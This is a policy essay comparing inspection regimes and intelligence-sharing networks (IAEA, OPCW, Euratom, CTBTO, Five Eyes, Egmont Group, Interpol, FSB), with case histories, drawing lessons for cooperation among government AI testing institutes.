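Managed access under the treaty lets a host protect legitimate secrets during an inspection. Suppose inspectors want to enter a factory that another state suspects of making nerve agent, but the factory really makes an unpatented drug. The managers may remove private papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. They may limit the chemical analysis to a yes-or-no answer on whether banned substances are present, so the inspectors never learn the drug's formula. If there are many rooms, the managers may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of them at random, and in exceptional cases they may let in only one inspector.

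In return, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question by some other means. For instance, a manager who keeps a reactor vessel under a sheet might let the team take a swab from its drain. The IAEA also uses managed access, under an additional protocol that many states have signed since 1997. The restrictions must not stop inspectors from reaching a credible conclusion.

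The method depends on a narrow question that can be answered yes or no from physical evidence, such as whether a chemical is present. Whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid is harder to answer without seeing what the model did and how the testers prompted it.

#### The inspection nobody has asked for

Any OPCW member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Inspectors must be inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of arriving in the country, and then have up to 84 hours to work.

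This is one of the strongest inspection powers written into any arms treaty, yet by 2024 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, as well as a retaliatory request against its own sites. It may also have to reveal how it came to suspect the site. Defenders of the rule could reply that the possibility of an inspection discourages cheating, but this can't be checked because no state has used the power.

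Governments have preferred gentler routes. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. OPCW staff collected their own samples and confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. They left its name and structure out of the public summary and put them in a classified report that every member state could read. This split suits findings with dangerous details, and a report on an AI model's knowledge of weapons could be divided in much the same way.

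### A body that can command firms, and one that shares everything

Both organisations reach companies through governments, whereas Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, deals with them directly. Its members are the EU states, and the European Commission does its work. Under Euratom's founding treaty of 1957, companies report their nuclear material straight to the Commission, whose inspectors have access at all times to places, data and people. If a company resists, the Commission can act without a vote of governments. It can get an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, or in urgent cases issue its own order and seek approval afterwards.

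The Commission can also punish a company that breaks the rules by issuing a warning, withdrawing nuclear material, or putting the firm under outside administration for up to four months, as it did in 1990 to a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany. Euratom is therefore supranational in a way that the IAEA is not. The IAEA inspects the same plants and checks the Commission's findings, so an operator's figures go first to the Commission and then to the IAEA. Euratom does not inspect material intended for defence, which suggests that even closely allied states might exempt military AI systems from a common inspector.

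The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), by contrast, shares its data with all its member states. Its worldwide network, planned to include 337 stations and laboratories, monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for signs of nuclear explosions, including radioactive particles. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which gives members both the raw data and its own analysis. When North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, members had a first estimate of the time, place and size within about two hours. The organisation leaves each government to decide from the evidence whether an event was a nuclear test.

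This openness does members little harm, because an earthquake record doesn't reveal a company's process or a spy's name. The stations also produce the data themselves, so no government loses bargaining power by contributing. Most AI evaluation data are not like this. The closest match might be reports of harmful incidents after a model's release, with the technical details removed.

The test-ban treaty has still not taken effect because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Until it does, the organisation cannot inspect a suspected test site. The treaty also sets a stricter rule for starting an inspection than the chemical weapons treaty does.

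| Body | Who receives the raw data | How an inspection starts against a state's or firm's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Agency staff who need them | The agency asks for a special inspection; if the state refuses, a simple majority of the Board can demand access |
| OPCW | Staff; members also receive declarations | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it |
| Euratom | The Commission, which passes figures to the IAEA | The Commission sends inspectors, if necessary with a court order |
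| CTBTO | All member states | It needs 30 of 51 council members in favour, once the treaty is in force |

Under the test-ban rule, 22 abstentions can block an inspection, whereas under the chemical rule abstaining helps it go ahead. A government that doesn't want to offend anyone will often abstain, so whether inspections go ahead by default may matter more than the size of the majority required.

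### Using what spies have found

A state that builds a secret plant will leave it out of its declaration, and inspectors who only check declarations will miss it. This happened in Iraq, where inspectors discovered a large nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, part of it at a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting regularly. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the discovery led the agency to move from checking what members reported about themselves to also accepting intelligence from members about each other.

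Intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other. Acton (2014) writes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that agencies are better at detecting early signs of a hidden programme, while inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove the suspicion. He considers exchanging information risky for both but essential to effective verification.

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson interviewed officials about how international bodies handle secret data. A draft chapter of their book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, describes three steps. A national team briefs a few selected staff, who lock away any papers it leaves behind. The body's own experts then compare the team's claim with satellite images, other states' reports and whatever their inspectors can find. Finally, the body publishes its conclusion without the details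 that would expose the source.

#### North Korea, 1992

After its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and sent the samples to laboratories. Separated plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. The results pointed to separation on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which meant that North Korea might have far more plutonium than it had declared.

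American satellite photographs then showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, whose composition could have settled the amount. North Korea called them military sites and refused to let inspectors in. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, showed the photographs to the Board in a closed session. The United States had agreed to this even though some governments in the room were friendly to North Korea and would learn something about what American satellites could see. The Board supported a special inspection. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the Board voted by 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to report the country to the Security Council.

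The agency had caught a false declaration by combining its own samples with intelligence from a member, but this did not enable it to enforce compliance. It never got the access it wanted, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

#### Syria and Iran

The United States and Israel shared far less intelligence about Syria, and shared it far later. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. American officials waited until April 2008 to tell the IAEA that they believed it had been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited the site that June and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria had already cleared the ruins and would not allow another visit. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. If the two governments had shared their intelligence before the strike, inspectors could have asked to see the building intact.

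In the Iranian case, the agency received a great deal of intelligence. From 2005 the United States gave it access to documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries and asked to see them. In 2008 the agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. The suppliers had in effect kept originator control over evidence in an international investigation. By November 2011 the agency had information from more than ten member states and from its own inquiries, and judged this information credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with some activity until 2009.

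Other members were uneasy about these methods, and Russia in particular objected to conclusions that drew on other countries' intelligence. In *Intel Inside* (2012), the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs complained that specialists had been changing the safeguards system for a decade without explaining the changes, even to the agency's member states.

Iran's case also shows that a body can lose access after finding a state in breach. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in later that month, and by early July Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The attacks make it impossible to say how Iran would have reacted to the vote alone.

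#### When the inspectors' network carried spies

Intelligence can also flow out of an inspecting body. In 1991 the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid a good deal, so the inspectors asked foreign intelligence services for help, and some inspectors began intercepting Iraqi radio traffic to learn where officials were moving documents. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them.

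In early 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that the United States had used the arrangement for its own purposes. American technicians had installed equipment for UNSCOM that relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras. According to the reports, they had built in antennas that picked up Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's leaders knowing. Those communications could help the United States target Iraq's forces or government, which was outside the UN's mandate.

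Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and many people had dismissed this as an excuse for obstruction. By the time the reports appeared, UNSCOM had already left Iraq ahead of American and British air strikes in December 1998, and it never returned. The Security Council set up a successor a year later, which employed its own staff on UN contracts. Blix, who led it, insisted that it should receive intelligence but not pass any on.

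The affair is relevant to AI evaluation because a government that lent engineers or testing software to an international body might learn things about foreign models that nobody had agreed to share. Other states would have good reason to suspect it even if it had done nothing wrong. Paying the body's staff from a common budget and letting all members inspect its software would reduce the suspicion, but the body would have to do without some of the best experts, who work for national agencies.

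### Does secrecy bring in more evidence?

Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations can help by keeping sensitive information secret, although scholars have usually praised them for making information public. The introduction to their book describes a "disclosure dilemma" for a government that knows of a violation. The government would gain from exposing the violation, which they call an incrimination benefit, but publishing the evidence will also lead others to change their behaviour in ways that hurt it, which they call adaptation costs. For example, when Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders used the warning to dig up and scatter the remains.

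If a government removes the sensitive details from an accusation, other governments cannot check it, and they know that the accuser has an interest in the outcome. Sharing the details only with trusted allies is not enough, because the government also needs other states' votes at the IAEA. Governments therefore often keep quiet, as the United States did in 1978 about signs that Pakistan was misleading it over its nuclear programme.

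A government can share secret evidence with an organisation that keeps it confidential, without making it public. A few of the organisation's experts check the evidence and announce a conclusion that others can believe. Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault, in contrast to the usual view of international organisations as conveyor belts for information.

Under the intelligence-sharing rule, B > p × L, information should be shared when the benefit exceeds the chance of a leak times the loss it would cause. A central organisation might work because it lowers the chance of a leak. If each government has a 2 per cent chance of leaking an item within a year, giving it to all 35 members of the Board creates a 51 per cent chance of a leak. Giving it only to one office with the same 2 per cent risk keeps the chance at 2 per cent, and all 35 governments can still act on the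 office's conclusion. Even an office five times as likely to leak would be much safer than the whole Board.

How secure such offices are is less certain. Carnegie and Carson report that leaks of sensitive information were rare at the institutions they studied, and that their interviewees broadly trusted the protections. But one official admitted that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers whose car, parked beside the OPCW's headquarters, held equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A central store of information about the weaknesses of unreleased AI models would attract the same kind of spying.

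#### The data

The book draws on a survey of 106 international organisations, almost half of which had some confidential process for sensitive information. Such processes are therefore common, though their number alone does not show that they help.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) compared the years before and after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) strengthened its protection of secrets. They collected data on when governments had given the agency intelligence and examined all known cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons. After the change, governments shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

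The first of these results is more convincing than the second. The reforms came just after the end of the cold war and the discoveries in Iraq, when the agency was also gaining new powers to inspect and new techniques for analysing samples. Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the cold war opened the way for reform. It might also have encouraged governments to cooperate with the agency and led some to give up their nuclear ambitions, even without the reforms. The sources are also uneven. Apart from the IAEA's own papers, the files that Carnegie and Carson published with the article come largely from the CIA's reading room and other declassified collections. Intelligence that other governments shared, or that remains secret, is likely to be missing.

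Their evidence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia supports the same conclusion. The United States held back intelligence about senior Serbian leaders until the tribunal adopted procedures to protect it. It then supplied material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the sitting president of Yugoslavia. The procedures were again not the only change, since NATO was at war with his government when the indictment came in May 1999.

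Commercial secrets can also make it hard to verify compliance. In a dispute with the EU over subsidies to its shipyards, South Korea refused to provide details of its firms' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation. An AI company that refused to show its test results to a foreign government would create the same doubt, which a trusted body could resolve by examining the results in private.

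#### Evidence that the accused cannot see

Unlike a firm in a European competition case, which can read most of the evidence against it, Iran could not read much of what the IAEA held, so it had little chance to point out a forged signature or an innocent explanation. The public had to trust the agency's description of papers it would never see, and governments that already distrusted the United States had no particular reason to trust that description.

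A competent secretariat can catch some false evidence. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff checked the names and dates, and its director general told the Security Council in March 2003 that the documents were not authentic. But they could do this because the forgery was crude and they had the documents themselves.

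Checking for forgeries also does not address what governments leave out. Carnegie and Carson accept that a state can give or withhold intelligence to decide who comes under scrutiny, and that outsiders will not know what it has withheld. The United States supplies more intelligence to the IAEA than any other country. *Briefly Noted* summarises the result as greater scrutiny of opponents such as Iran and less of American partners such as Pakistan. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has much narrower rights there. Still, a body that relied on one country's tips about other countries' AI models would probably learn little about that country's own models.

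Inspectors can partly meet the objection by treating intelligence as a lead and collecting fresh evidence that the accused can examine. The agency collected both the North Korean plutonium samples and the Syrian uranium particles on its own visits. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be for the body's own staff to rerun the disputed test while the developer watches, which would require access to the model.

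## Networks in which national agencies keep their own data

The basic rule of a network is originator control, which means that a member must get permission from the supplier of an item before passing it on. Intelligence services also call this the third-party rule. Originator control let governments stop the IAEA from giving Iran copies of their papers.

### From a marked letter to a suspension

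Colombia went through every stage of the rule within a month in 2024. Its financial intelligence unit, which analyses banks' reports of suspicious payments, belongs to the Egmont Group, a worldwide network of such units. Israel's unit sent Colombia's a letter about the purchase of Pegasus, Israeli phone spyware.

The supplier first marks the item with its conditions. The Israeli letter could not leave the Colombian unit without Israel's prior written consent, according to the passage quoted in The Rage's *Colombia Implicates Financial Intelligence Unit In Pegasus Scandal*. Intelligence services have standard codes for such conditions. On an American document, "REL TO USA, GBR" means only American and British officials may read it, and "ORCON" means a reader must ask the originating agency before sending it anywhere else.

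The supplier then releases the item to a named partner, which has to ask before using it more widely. The letter reached Bogotá on 27 August, and Luis Eduardo Llinás, who ran the Colombian unit, said that his staff asked Israel for this permission the same day (W Radio, *Egmont Group confirma suspensión de Colombia por “divulgación no autorizada de información”*, 2024). Israel agreed in part, allowing the unit to share the letter only with the national prosecutor's office.

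On 4 September President Gustavo Petro read the letter on national television. It concerned an alleged payment of 11 million dollars in cash, flown from Bogotá to Tel Aviv in 2021 under his predecessor. Petro argued that citizens had a right to the truth and that the restriction did not bind him, because Colombia no longer had diplomatic relations with Israel.

Infobae's *Colombia vuelve al Grupo Egmont y recupera acceso a la red global* (2026) reports that nine days later, the Egmont Group penalized Colombia by cutting off its access to the Egmont Secure Web, the group's protected messaging system. Colombia stayed a member, according to Semana's *Colombia recuperó el acceso al intercambio de datos del Grupo Egmont* (2026), but it lost the channel through which units request and share financial intelligence. It regained access only in October 2026.

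The unit had asked for permission, as the rule requires, but it could not make its own president abide by the answer. The government later acknowledged gaps in its rules. Caracol Radio's *Colombia busca volver al Grupo Egmont con reglas vía decreto tras suspensión* (2026) describes a draft decree requiring public officials to respect a foreign unit's conditions. An AI testing institute would have the same difficulty if its ministers wanted to publish a partner's findings about a dangerous model, so the partner would have to judge whether it could trust the government as well as the institute.

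### What the rule protects and what it blocks

Under originator control, the supplier chooses the recipients of each item, so it can limit the most damaging items to a few partners and circulate harmless material widely. The supplier can also limit what a recipient does with an item. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency explains in *Surveillance by intelligence services* that the recipient may use the data only for the agreed purpose.

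In a chapter on *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, the agency says the rule also stops a report from appearing to confirm itself. Suppose Denmark tells Germany that a man is buying explosives, Germany passes this to Poland without naming its source, and Poland passes it to Denmark. Danish analysts would think that another service had confirmed their report. If Germany has to ask Denmark before sharing the report, Danish officials know where it has gone and are less likely to mistake it for independent confirmation.

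The same requirement makes it hard to combine fragments from different countries. Suppose an analyst wants to send the police a warning that draws on five services' material, and each service independently agrees four times out of five. The probability that all five agree is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent. With ten services, it is about 11 per cent. The analyst can leave out the fragments whose owners refuse, but the remaining ones may no longer show the connection, and he still has to wait for the slowest reply.

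Suppliers are especially reluctant to let their material reach a court, where defence lawyers can question it. In 2004 a Hamburg court had the case of Mounir el-Motassadeq, whom prosecutors accused of helping the hijackers of 11 September 2001. The United States held an al-Qaeda member who might have given evidence, but did not provide access to him. Aldrich reports that this contributed to Motassadeq's early release. German courts later convicted him again.

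### The oversight gap

Most democracies have a committee or commission that checks whether their intelligence services obey the law. The Fundamental Rights Agency found that services also use the third-party rule to keep these overseers away from anything involving foreign partners. Whether a country's own overseers count as a "third party" is often unclear. A member of the German commission that reviews wiretaps wondered how far the rule limited the commission's work, since the German statute mentions no such limit.

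Even an overseer with full access to its own country's service can review only that service's part in an exchange. The Dutch oversight body wrote that it can examine whether the Dutch service lawfully provided or received data, but often cannot establish whether a foreign service lawfully collected it. If a country's law forbids its service to tap a citizen's phone without a warrant, a partner service could tap the phone and send the transcript. The home overseers would see their service receiving a foreign report, and the partner's overseers would see their own service spying on a foreigner, which their law may allow. About:intel's *Oversight Cooperation* describes how data that crosses a border escapes national review in this way because overseers in different countries rarely work together.

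In an early example from Norway, Israeli intelligence officers turned out to be working inside the country with its security police. The head of the security police had to resign, but the parliamentary inquiry learned little about the relationship between the two services.

*Minimum safeguards on intelligence sharing required under international human rights law* (2019), by the anti-surveillance campaign group Privacy International, reports that most countries have no legislation on intelligence sharing and that most sharing agreements are secret. Oversight bodies share part of the group's concern. In a joint statement described in Privacy International's *Unregulated intelligence sharing poses substantive risks to human rights*, those from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland listed the third-party rule among the limits on their work. They also lacked a specific legal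 basis for cooperating with each other. From 2015 the five had run parallel national investigations into how their services handled data on foreign fighters, which let them cooperate without exchanging secrets.

National law can narrow the gap. Croatia, Estonia, Germany and Hungary require their intelligence services to keep records of exchanges with foreign partners, so overseers at least know what to ask about. Zerda argues in *Tell Me Your Secrets and I'll Tell You Mine* that New Zealand's 2017 intelligence law gives strong protection against complicity in partners' abuses.

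Pooling data in one office doesn't remove the problem if the suppliers keep control. Europol gets the vast majority of its information from member states, so the rule covers most of what it holds. According to *The Future of Europol's Parliamentary Oversight* (2014), the rule has also hampered the European Parliament and the EU's Court of Justice. Members of a parliament investigating why ministers ignored a warning about an AI model could be barred from reading the warning because it came from a foreign institute.

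### Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their cooperation grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). Under the agreement, each side shares all its interception work unless it has a reason to exclude something and the other side agrees. This is unusual, because officials in most intelligence partnerships need a reason to share an item.

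Aldrich wrote in 2004 that sharing between the American, British, Canadian and Australian services was so complete that readers often could not tell which country had produced a report. These four countries and New Zealand form the Five Eyes network, which has no common headquarters. Their agencies divide up the work of collection, use common procedures and post staff in each other's offices. Originator control still applies to sharing with outsiders, so a member that wants to pass a partner's report to France, for example, has to ask that partner first.

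When countries share this much, one disloyal insider can expose the secrets of several of them. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Russia secrets from 2007 until his arrest in January 2012, many of them from the allies' shared systems. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, gave journalists documents that revealed British and Australian operations as well as American ones. The five countries kept sharing after both cases, presumably because each gained more than it expected to lose through leaks.

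The members are not equal. After New Zealand refused entry to an American warship in 1985 because of its ban on nuclear weapons, the United States cut much of the intelligence it gave New Zealand. New Zealand stayed in the group and kept working with the others. Smaller members can also withhold data. In January 2016 Canada disclosed that its signals agency had stopped sharing some data with the other four members because it had failed to hide details that could identify Canadians. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to take part in strikes it considered illegal. The American secretary of state called the report false.

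Outsiders know about the Five Eyes mostly from leaks, declassified papers and former officials, so it is hard to judge how much the sharing achieves. The research also has a national slant. Tuinier reviewed 274 academic publications on intelligence cooperation between 1990 and 2019 and found that British and American authors had written 44 per cent of them. The depth of the exchange is well documented, but few groups of states could copy it soon, because the five began as wartime allies and have had eighty years to build trust.

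### The Egmont Group

The Egmont Group has far more members, but they exchange much less. The group began with a meeting of financial intelligence units on 9 June 1995 and had 177 members in September 2024. The Colombian unit put the number at more than 186 in October 2026. Banks report suspicious payments to their national unit, and a unit that needs information from abroad asks the unit that holds it. The group does not investigate anyone and has no common file of suspects.

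The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) sets binding rules for requests. A request must describe the case, its link to the country in question and, as far as possible, the intended use of the answer. A unit that sends the same request to many countries must explain why it included each one. The principles encourage the receiving unit to send at least a partial answer within 30 business days, and the answer must state who may see the information and for what purpose. The receiving unit may refuse if the requesting unit cannot protect the information or gives little in return, but it must justify the refusal.

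The principles favour letting units pass on the information they receive. If a unit names in its request the authorities it wants to inform, such as the police, it may assume that the supplier consents unless the supplier explicitly refuses. The supplier may refuse only on certain grounds, for instance that disclosure could damage a criminal investigation. Any other onward use needs prior authorisation. A network of AI institutes could adopt the same default for urgent warnings, so that a slow reply from one institute would not stop another from alerting the operators of its country's power grid.

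A small secretariat runs the messaging system day to day and supports the meetings. The charter of the Egmont Group (2025) leaves decisions to the heads of all the units, who act by consensus. To prevent deadlock, the chair can rule that the group has dealt with a member's objection, and that member can then no longer block the decision. Every member pays a fee that rises with the size and wealth of its economy. Colombia pays 50,000 dollars a year, according to Caracol Radio's *Colombia cumplió requisitos para reingresar a Grupo Egmont y compartir inteligencia financiera* (2026).

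#### Cutting a member off

The Egmont Group (2015) set out escalating penalties in its compliance process, from a warning, through exclusion from meetings and loss of the messaging system, to suspension and expulsion. Breaking the prior-consent rule is one of the listed offences. The process can take more than a year, so the charter also lets the chair cut off a dangerous member immediately and ask the heads of units to confirm the decision afterwards. In *Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia*, Franków-Jaśkiewicz (2024) called the suspension of Colombia's unit an emergency measure.

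The Egmont Group suspended Nigeria's membership rights in 2017. The group's *Co Chairs Statement* (2017) cites repeated failures to protect confidential information, including material from foreign units, and doubts about the Nigerian unit's independence from the country's financial crimes police. The group lifted the suspension in 2018, after Nigeria changed its law.

The Vatican's unit lost access to the messaging system in November 2019, after Vatican police investigating a London property deal raided its offices and took computers and documents. America magazine's *Vatican financial watchdog now a 'shell' after being raided by police* (2019) reports that a board member who resigned told the Associated Press the unit was an "empty shell" that could neither receive nor share information. The Egmont Group restored access in January 2020. Barbagallo (2020), in *Declaration of the President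 of the Financial Information Authority (AIF)*, credited assurances about Egmont data and an agreement with the Vatican's prosecutor. National Catholic Reporter's *Vatican rejoins financial intelligence network after raid* (2020) adds that this agreement covered the seized documents.

All three governments changed a law, a decree or an agreement to get back in, which is good evidence that they valued access. But none of them is a leading supplier of financial intelligence, and the group has not shown that it could pressure the United States, whose help many members need, into similar changes. Alberto Lozano, who ran Colombia's unit from 2003 to 2006, said in Blu Radio's *Claves del regreso al Grupo Egmont* that the Americans had practically chaired the meeting on Colombia's return and had wanted a fresh start after the country's change of government. He had left the unit two decades earlier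 and offered no documents, so his account is weak evidence. If he is right, Colombia's return depended more on a powerful member's wishes than on the decree.

Suspending a member also harms people who had no part in the breach. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report* expected the suspension to make it harder for Colombia to detect drug traffickers' payments. Other countries presumably lost useful information from Colombia.

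#### Finding a shared suspect without exchanging lists

A financial intelligence unit that wants to ask about a suspect has to guess which country has information about him. The EU's units can use Ma3tch to find out. This tool runs on their own network, FIU.net, which the Egmont Group accepts as a secure alternative to its messaging system. Each unit turns its list of suspects into codes and sends only the codes. Other units compare the codes with their own lists on their own computers, and ask for details only where a code matches.

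A toy version shows the principle. Give each letter its place in the alphabet (A = 1, B = 2 and so on), add up the letters of the name, add the year of birth, and keep the last two digits. Two units with three invented suspects each would get these codes:

| Unit | Suspect, year of birth | Letters + year | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana Berg, 1970 | 48 + 1970 = 2018 | 18 |
| A | Eva Lind, 1965 | 67 + 1965 = 2032 | 32 |
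| A | Tom Hale, 1982 | 74 + 1982 = 2056 | 56 |
| B | Tom Hale, 1982 | 74 + 1982 = 2056 | 56 |
| B | Ida Voss, 1943 | 89 + 1943 = 2032 | 32 |
| B | Max Roth, 1991 | 99 + 1991 = 2090 | 90 |

Unit A sends the numbers 18, 32 and 56. Unit B finds 56 and 32 on its own list, so it asks A about Tom Hale and Ida Voss. Unit A confirms that it is also looking at Hale, and the two units can exchange files under the usual rules. Voss is a false match, because she happens to have the same code as Eva Lind, who is on A's list. Unit B has therefore told A unnecessarily that it suspects Voss. Neither unit has revealed Berg, Lind or Roth by name.

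If there are 100 possible codes and A uses three, an unrelated person has a 3 per cent chance of a false match, so a list of 1,000 unrelated people at B would produce about 30. With a million codes, B would almost never get a false match, but it could check whether A suspects a particular person. If B worked out Eva Lind's code and found it among A's codes, it could be nearly certain that A suspects her. A designer therefore has to balance the number of questions wasted on false matches against the risk of this kind of guessing.

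Real systems use formulas that are much harder to reverse, and they standardise spellings so that small differences do not hide a match. AI institutes could use such a tool to check whether two of them had found the same flaw in a model. They would first need a standard way of describing flaws, since two testers rarely word a jailbreak identically.

A decentralised tool still needs an organisation to host it. Europol ran FIU.net from 2016, but in 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor found that running it involved personal data that Europol had no right to process. The European Commission took over the network in 2021.

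### Interpol

Interpol, which connects the police forces of 196 countries, is more centralised than the Egmont Group. Each member runs a national bureau that links its police to the network, and a secretariat of about a thousand people in Lyon maintains shared databases of wanted people, fingerprints and stolen passports. The country that supplies a record remains responsible for it and can block particular countries from seeing it. A border guard who scans a passport gets an answer within seconds because the country that supplied the record agreed in advance to share it.

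The best-known entry is the red notice, which asks police worldwide to find a person and, where local law allows, hold them until a court can consider extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it from acting in political, military, religious or racial matters, but governments have repeatedly used notices to pursue critics and refugees abroad.

Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer from Bahrain, had refugee status in Australia when he flew to Thailand on holiday in November 2018. Thai police arrested him at the airport because Bahrain had obtained an Interpol red notice against him. Interpol's policy, however, barred notices against refugees at the request of the country they had fled. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him until February 2019.

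Interpol had already tightened its checks by then. Since 2016 a task force at its secretariat in Lyon has reviewed requests for red notices, and a separate commission can order the deletion of a record after a complaint. Members can also send each other wanted-person alerts called diffusions, which reach their recipients before the secretariat has checked them. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Interpol required Russia to send its diffusions through the secretariat.

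A shared register of warnings about AI models would be open to similar abuse. A government could file an exaggerated warning against a foreign competitor's product, and other countries might block the product before anyone had checked the claim. Central staff would need the right to reject an entry, and the government that filed it would have to show them its evidence so that they could tell if it was wrong.

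### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) works mainly on policy, and some proposals for an AI body use it as a model. The G20, a group of large economies, created it in April 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, together with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They decide by consensus. The FSB's secretariat of a few dozen people works at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel.

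The FSB relies on peer review because its charter creates no legal obligations. A team of officials from other members sends a country questions about, for example, how it would wind up a failing bank. The team drafts a report, the members discuss it with the country's officials, and the FSB publishes the final version with recommendations. Members have also promised to let the IMF and the World Bank assess their financial systems every five years.

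This pressure has limits. In 2011 the FSB publicly named Libya and Venezuela, neither of which was a member, as uncooperative on financial standards. Its members have missed deadlines without formal penalty. They were due to apply the last part of the Basel III rules on bank capital from January 2023, but the EU began to apply most of it in 2025 and Britain postponed it to 2027.

The regulators added a small central store for secret data. Since 2013, supervisors have collected figures from the world's largest banks on whom the banks lend to and borrow from, and sent them to a data hub at the Bank for International Settlements. The hub's staff combine the figures into reports for the participating supervisors, who can then see when several banks depend on the same borrower, which no single supervisor could see in its own files. A network can therefore pool one narrow kind of data and leave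 the rest with its members.

### Networks and central organisations compared

The table marks each entry as evidence, where a documented case supports it, or as argument, where it follows from how the arrangement works.

| | Network | Central organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if members consent in advance, slow if they must ask each time (evidence) | Fast for automatic data, slow for disputed cases (evidence) |
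| Depth | Very deep among a few close allies, shallow among many states (evidence) | Deep on the narrow subject that a treaty covers (evidence) |
| Equality among members | Equal rules, but large suppliers choose whom to help (evidence) | All members can rely on the same findings, though not all sit on the board (evidence) |
| Accountability | National overseers see only their own side of an exchange (evidence) | One set of files is easier to audit, if the suppliers allow it (argument) |
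| Survival when a major member leaves | The others keep their files and channels but lose its supply (argument) | The organisation continues with less money (evidence) and less data (argument) |

How quickly a body shares data seems to depend more on when its members consent than on what type of body it is. Interpol's passport checks and the test-ban organisation's seismic readings are both quick because nobody has to give permission for each item, even though only the test-ban organisation collects its own data. The Egmont Group is slow, with a six-week target, and so is the IAEA, which has spent years in argument over Iran. AI institutes could agree in advance to send a few kinds of finding, such as a jailbreak that works on a released model, to every partner immediately.

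The Five Eyes share so much intelligence partly because they trusted each other before they built the network, so other states that copied its rules would not necessarily share as much. Governments do open sensitive sites to international inspectors they do not trust, but only under a treaty and to answer a narrow question.

No network of this kind is known to have lost its largest supplier of information. If the United States left the Five Eyes, the other four members could go on exchanging their own intelligence, but they would have much less to exchange. At least one central organisation has recently lost its longtime largest funder. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and the organisation survived after cutting its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. If the leading AI developers' home state left an AI body, whether a network or a central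 organisation, the body could find other funders but might have no other way to learn about those developers' unreleased models.

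## How government AI testing institutes work together

Government institutes that test AI models are much newer than the Egmont Group, which has had three decades to work out its rules for exchanging secrets. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and other countries followed. By May 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had announced a network to connect them, according to TIME. Experts from the members first met in San Francisco that November.

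### Members and powers

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany had seemed likely to join because they signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government named Kenya as the final member instead.

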